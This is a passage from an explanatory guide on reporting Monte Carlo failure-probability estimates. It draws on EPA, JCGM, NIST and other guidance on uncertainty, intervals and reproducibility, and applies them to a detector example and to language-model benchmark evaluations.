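| Method | Plain sampling, number of runs fixed in advance, seeds and code attached |
| Result | 68 failures; failure probability 0.00068, 95% exact interval 0.00053 to 0.00086 |
| Diagnostics | Program gave the right answer on a known case; five batches of 20,000 had 11, 15, 12, 17 and 13 failures |
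| Not tested | Snow, dirty lenses, deliberate attacks |

A report on importance sampling would also need the proposal distribution and the weight diagnostics.

The EPA requires most of these entries in risk assessments that use Monte Carlo methods, including the model and software, the input and output distributions with reasons for choosing them, and enough information for others to reproduce the result. If analysts suspect that inputs are correlated but can't measure the correlation, they should report results for a range of assumptions about it. In the running example at t = 3, they could report 0.007 for a correlation of 0.5 alongside 0.00135 for independent inputs.

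EPA also tells analysts to disclose which sources of uncertainty they have left out. This would help prevent the overconfidence that the Lewis review criticised in the Reactor Safety Study. Burmaster and Anderson (1994) had already proposed 14 principles in *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques*, intended partly to separate assumptions from data. In the example, the weather shares are data, but the claim that next year will be similar is an assumption.

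JCGM asks for the estimate, its standard uncertainty, and the interval's endpoints, probability and type. It recommends giving the uncertainty to one or two significant digits and rounding the estimate to the same decimal place. The report would then give the detector's estimated failure probability as 0.00068, with a standard error of 0.00008.

Two parts of JCGM's guidance need care when the result is a failure probability. Its "coverage interval" describes the spread of a quantity such as the score, so it doesn't shrink towards zero width as the number of runs grows, unlike a confidence interval for the failure probability. JCGM warns against confusing the two. It also suggests that a million draws are often enough to find the limits that contain 95% of a quantity's values, but in the running example at t = 4.5, a million draws would produce only three or four failures.

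NAAIMES requires evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, acknowledge what they have excluded, and match the conditions of use as closely as practical. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results apply outside the test. But the guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not cover estimates of how often a model responds harmfully.

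NIST has drafted voluntary practices for automated language-model benchmarks. It invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists the aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility.

A tester should also state whether an accuracy score refers to a fixed set of questions or to all similar ones, a distinction that Keller and colleagues draw in their report for NIST. For that report, NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the performance of each language model. The mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but ExecutiveGov adds that they must be correctly specified. A tester who uses one should therefore publish its formula and assumptions.

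Publishing the inputs, responses and labels helps most when readers disagree about the definition of failure. If a reader thinks the detector should count as failing at a probability of 20% instead of 10%, she can recount the failures from the published responses without running the model again. When the data are private or dangerous, the tester can give an independent reviewer access instead.
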